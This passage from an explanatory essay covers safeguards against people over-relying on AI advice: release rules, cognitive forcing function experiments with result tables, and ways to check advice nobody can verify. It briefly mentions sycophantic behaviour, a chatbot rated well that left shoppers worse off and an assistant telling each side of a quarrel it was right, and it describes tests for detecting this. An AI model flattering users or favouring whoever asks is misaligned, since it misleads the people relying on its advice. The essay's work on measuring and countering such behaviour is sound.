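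In the worked example, the condition on over-reliance would have blocked the update, but the accuracy condition would not have, because the advice was as accurate as before. To measure over-reliance, developers can give caseworkers old claims with known outcomes, so that nobody's money depends on the trial. This takes staff away from their work, and they may be more careful in a trial than when they are busy with real claims.

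The trial also has to be large. If over-reliance is about 25%, measuring it to within five points takes about 290 wrong recommendations, or about 1,450 recommendations in total if a fifth are wrong. With only the 20 wrong recommendations in the example, the margin of error would be about 19 points.

A strict rule will sometimes block a good update by chance, while a lenient one lets small losses through. The rule compares each version with the best earlier one because, if developers compared it only with the version just before it, ten updates that each lost one point of accuracy could all pass and lower accuracy by ten points. The rule can't catch problems that neither the test set nor the trial measures, such as a new kind of fraud.

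A rule based on immediate ratings would have slightly favoured the chatbot that left the shoppers in Liang's study worse off. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release. This shows that OpenAI saw the need for a stricter rule, but not that such a rule works.

### Getting people to check before they accept

After release, the last safeguard comes when a caseworker reads a new score and decides what to do. Designers can add a step, called a cognitive forcing function, that makes people think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

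Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three "forcing" designs instead made people click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Each person tried two designs. The table groups the forcing designs together and shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
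| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Judging by the averages, people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%, which would cancel out most of the gain. When the AI was wrong, people still did much better with no AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

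People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a team that chose a design by user ratings could easily drop the forcing designs and lose their protection against such errors. For the whole decision, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested other designs with 400 crowdworkers. They answered difficult logic questions, received advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. The researchers added a reminder to verify the advice, highlighted words the model had been unsure of, or removed the stated answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. The results cover only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

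| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance. Under-reliance appeared to rise, though not significantly. Only the reminder improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04). None of the designs improved that balance on another task, estimating the number of objects in a picture. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

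A newer experiment with 214 people is harder to interpret. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked people to review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. The group that looked for assumptions over-relied on the AI less than the group that considered changes, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt.

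The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. In its estimates, people prompted to look for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people without a prompt had. The model also estimated higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show the opposite. Both contradictions would disappear if the model had predicted mistakes instead of accurate answers, and its results would then favour the prompt about assumptions. Until someone clarifies which it predicted, the study is weak evidence for either conclusion.

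Reviews also disagree about whether design changes help people rely on advice appropriately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check advice independently. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions increased over-reliance, and mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, design changes improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

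None of these three experiments tested prompts in a deployed tool, and 20 of the 22 in the review used novices. People at work may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker over-reliance, or none, where experts did a task from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. That trial is a reason not to assume that caseworkers would follow wrong advice as often as crowdworkers do, although it did not test a safeguard.

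A prompt on every fraud score would also slow down the caseworkers who already check. Developers could show it only on claims where the model is unsure or has often been wrong, but it would then not appear when the model is confident and wrong in a new way. Research cited by *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that making checking more worthwhile reduced over-reliance, so developers could also, for example, place the bank records one click away from the score.

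### When nobody can verify the answer

Some advice can't be checked against a known outcome, but parts of it may still be checkable. When a recommender suggests a song, anyone can check whether the singer is named correctly, even though nobody can verify that the listener ought to like it. If an assistant advises someone to leave a rented flat, a lawyer can check the stated notice period. Developers can check these parts for correctness and use approval only for the rest. They can also ask the same person to rate the advice again a month later, though by then she may be defending a decision she has already made.

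To test an assistant's advice about quarrels, developers can describe the same dispute to it twice, once from each person's side. If it tells each person that they were right and the other was wrong, it is favouring whoever asks. Developers can establish this without deciding who was at fault. Writing the paired descriptions takes work, and the test won't catch an assistant that sides with the person at fault in both versions.

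A panel of people who judge separately can provide a provisional standard. If nine out of ten think a reply encourages someone to act cruelly, developers have good reason to treat the reply as faulty, although panelists can share a prejudice. If the panel splits evenly, developers shouldn't train the model as if either view were correct. They can have the assistant present both views, or let users choose between styles of advice.

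Users can also judge more of an answer for themselves if it includes its sources. *Is That Clear?* reviews research by Kim and others, which found that sources can help people reject wrong answers from a language model but can also make them less willing to ask follow-up questions. Where none of these checks is practical, developers can still give approval less weight in training, though Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that this will make the assistant less popular.
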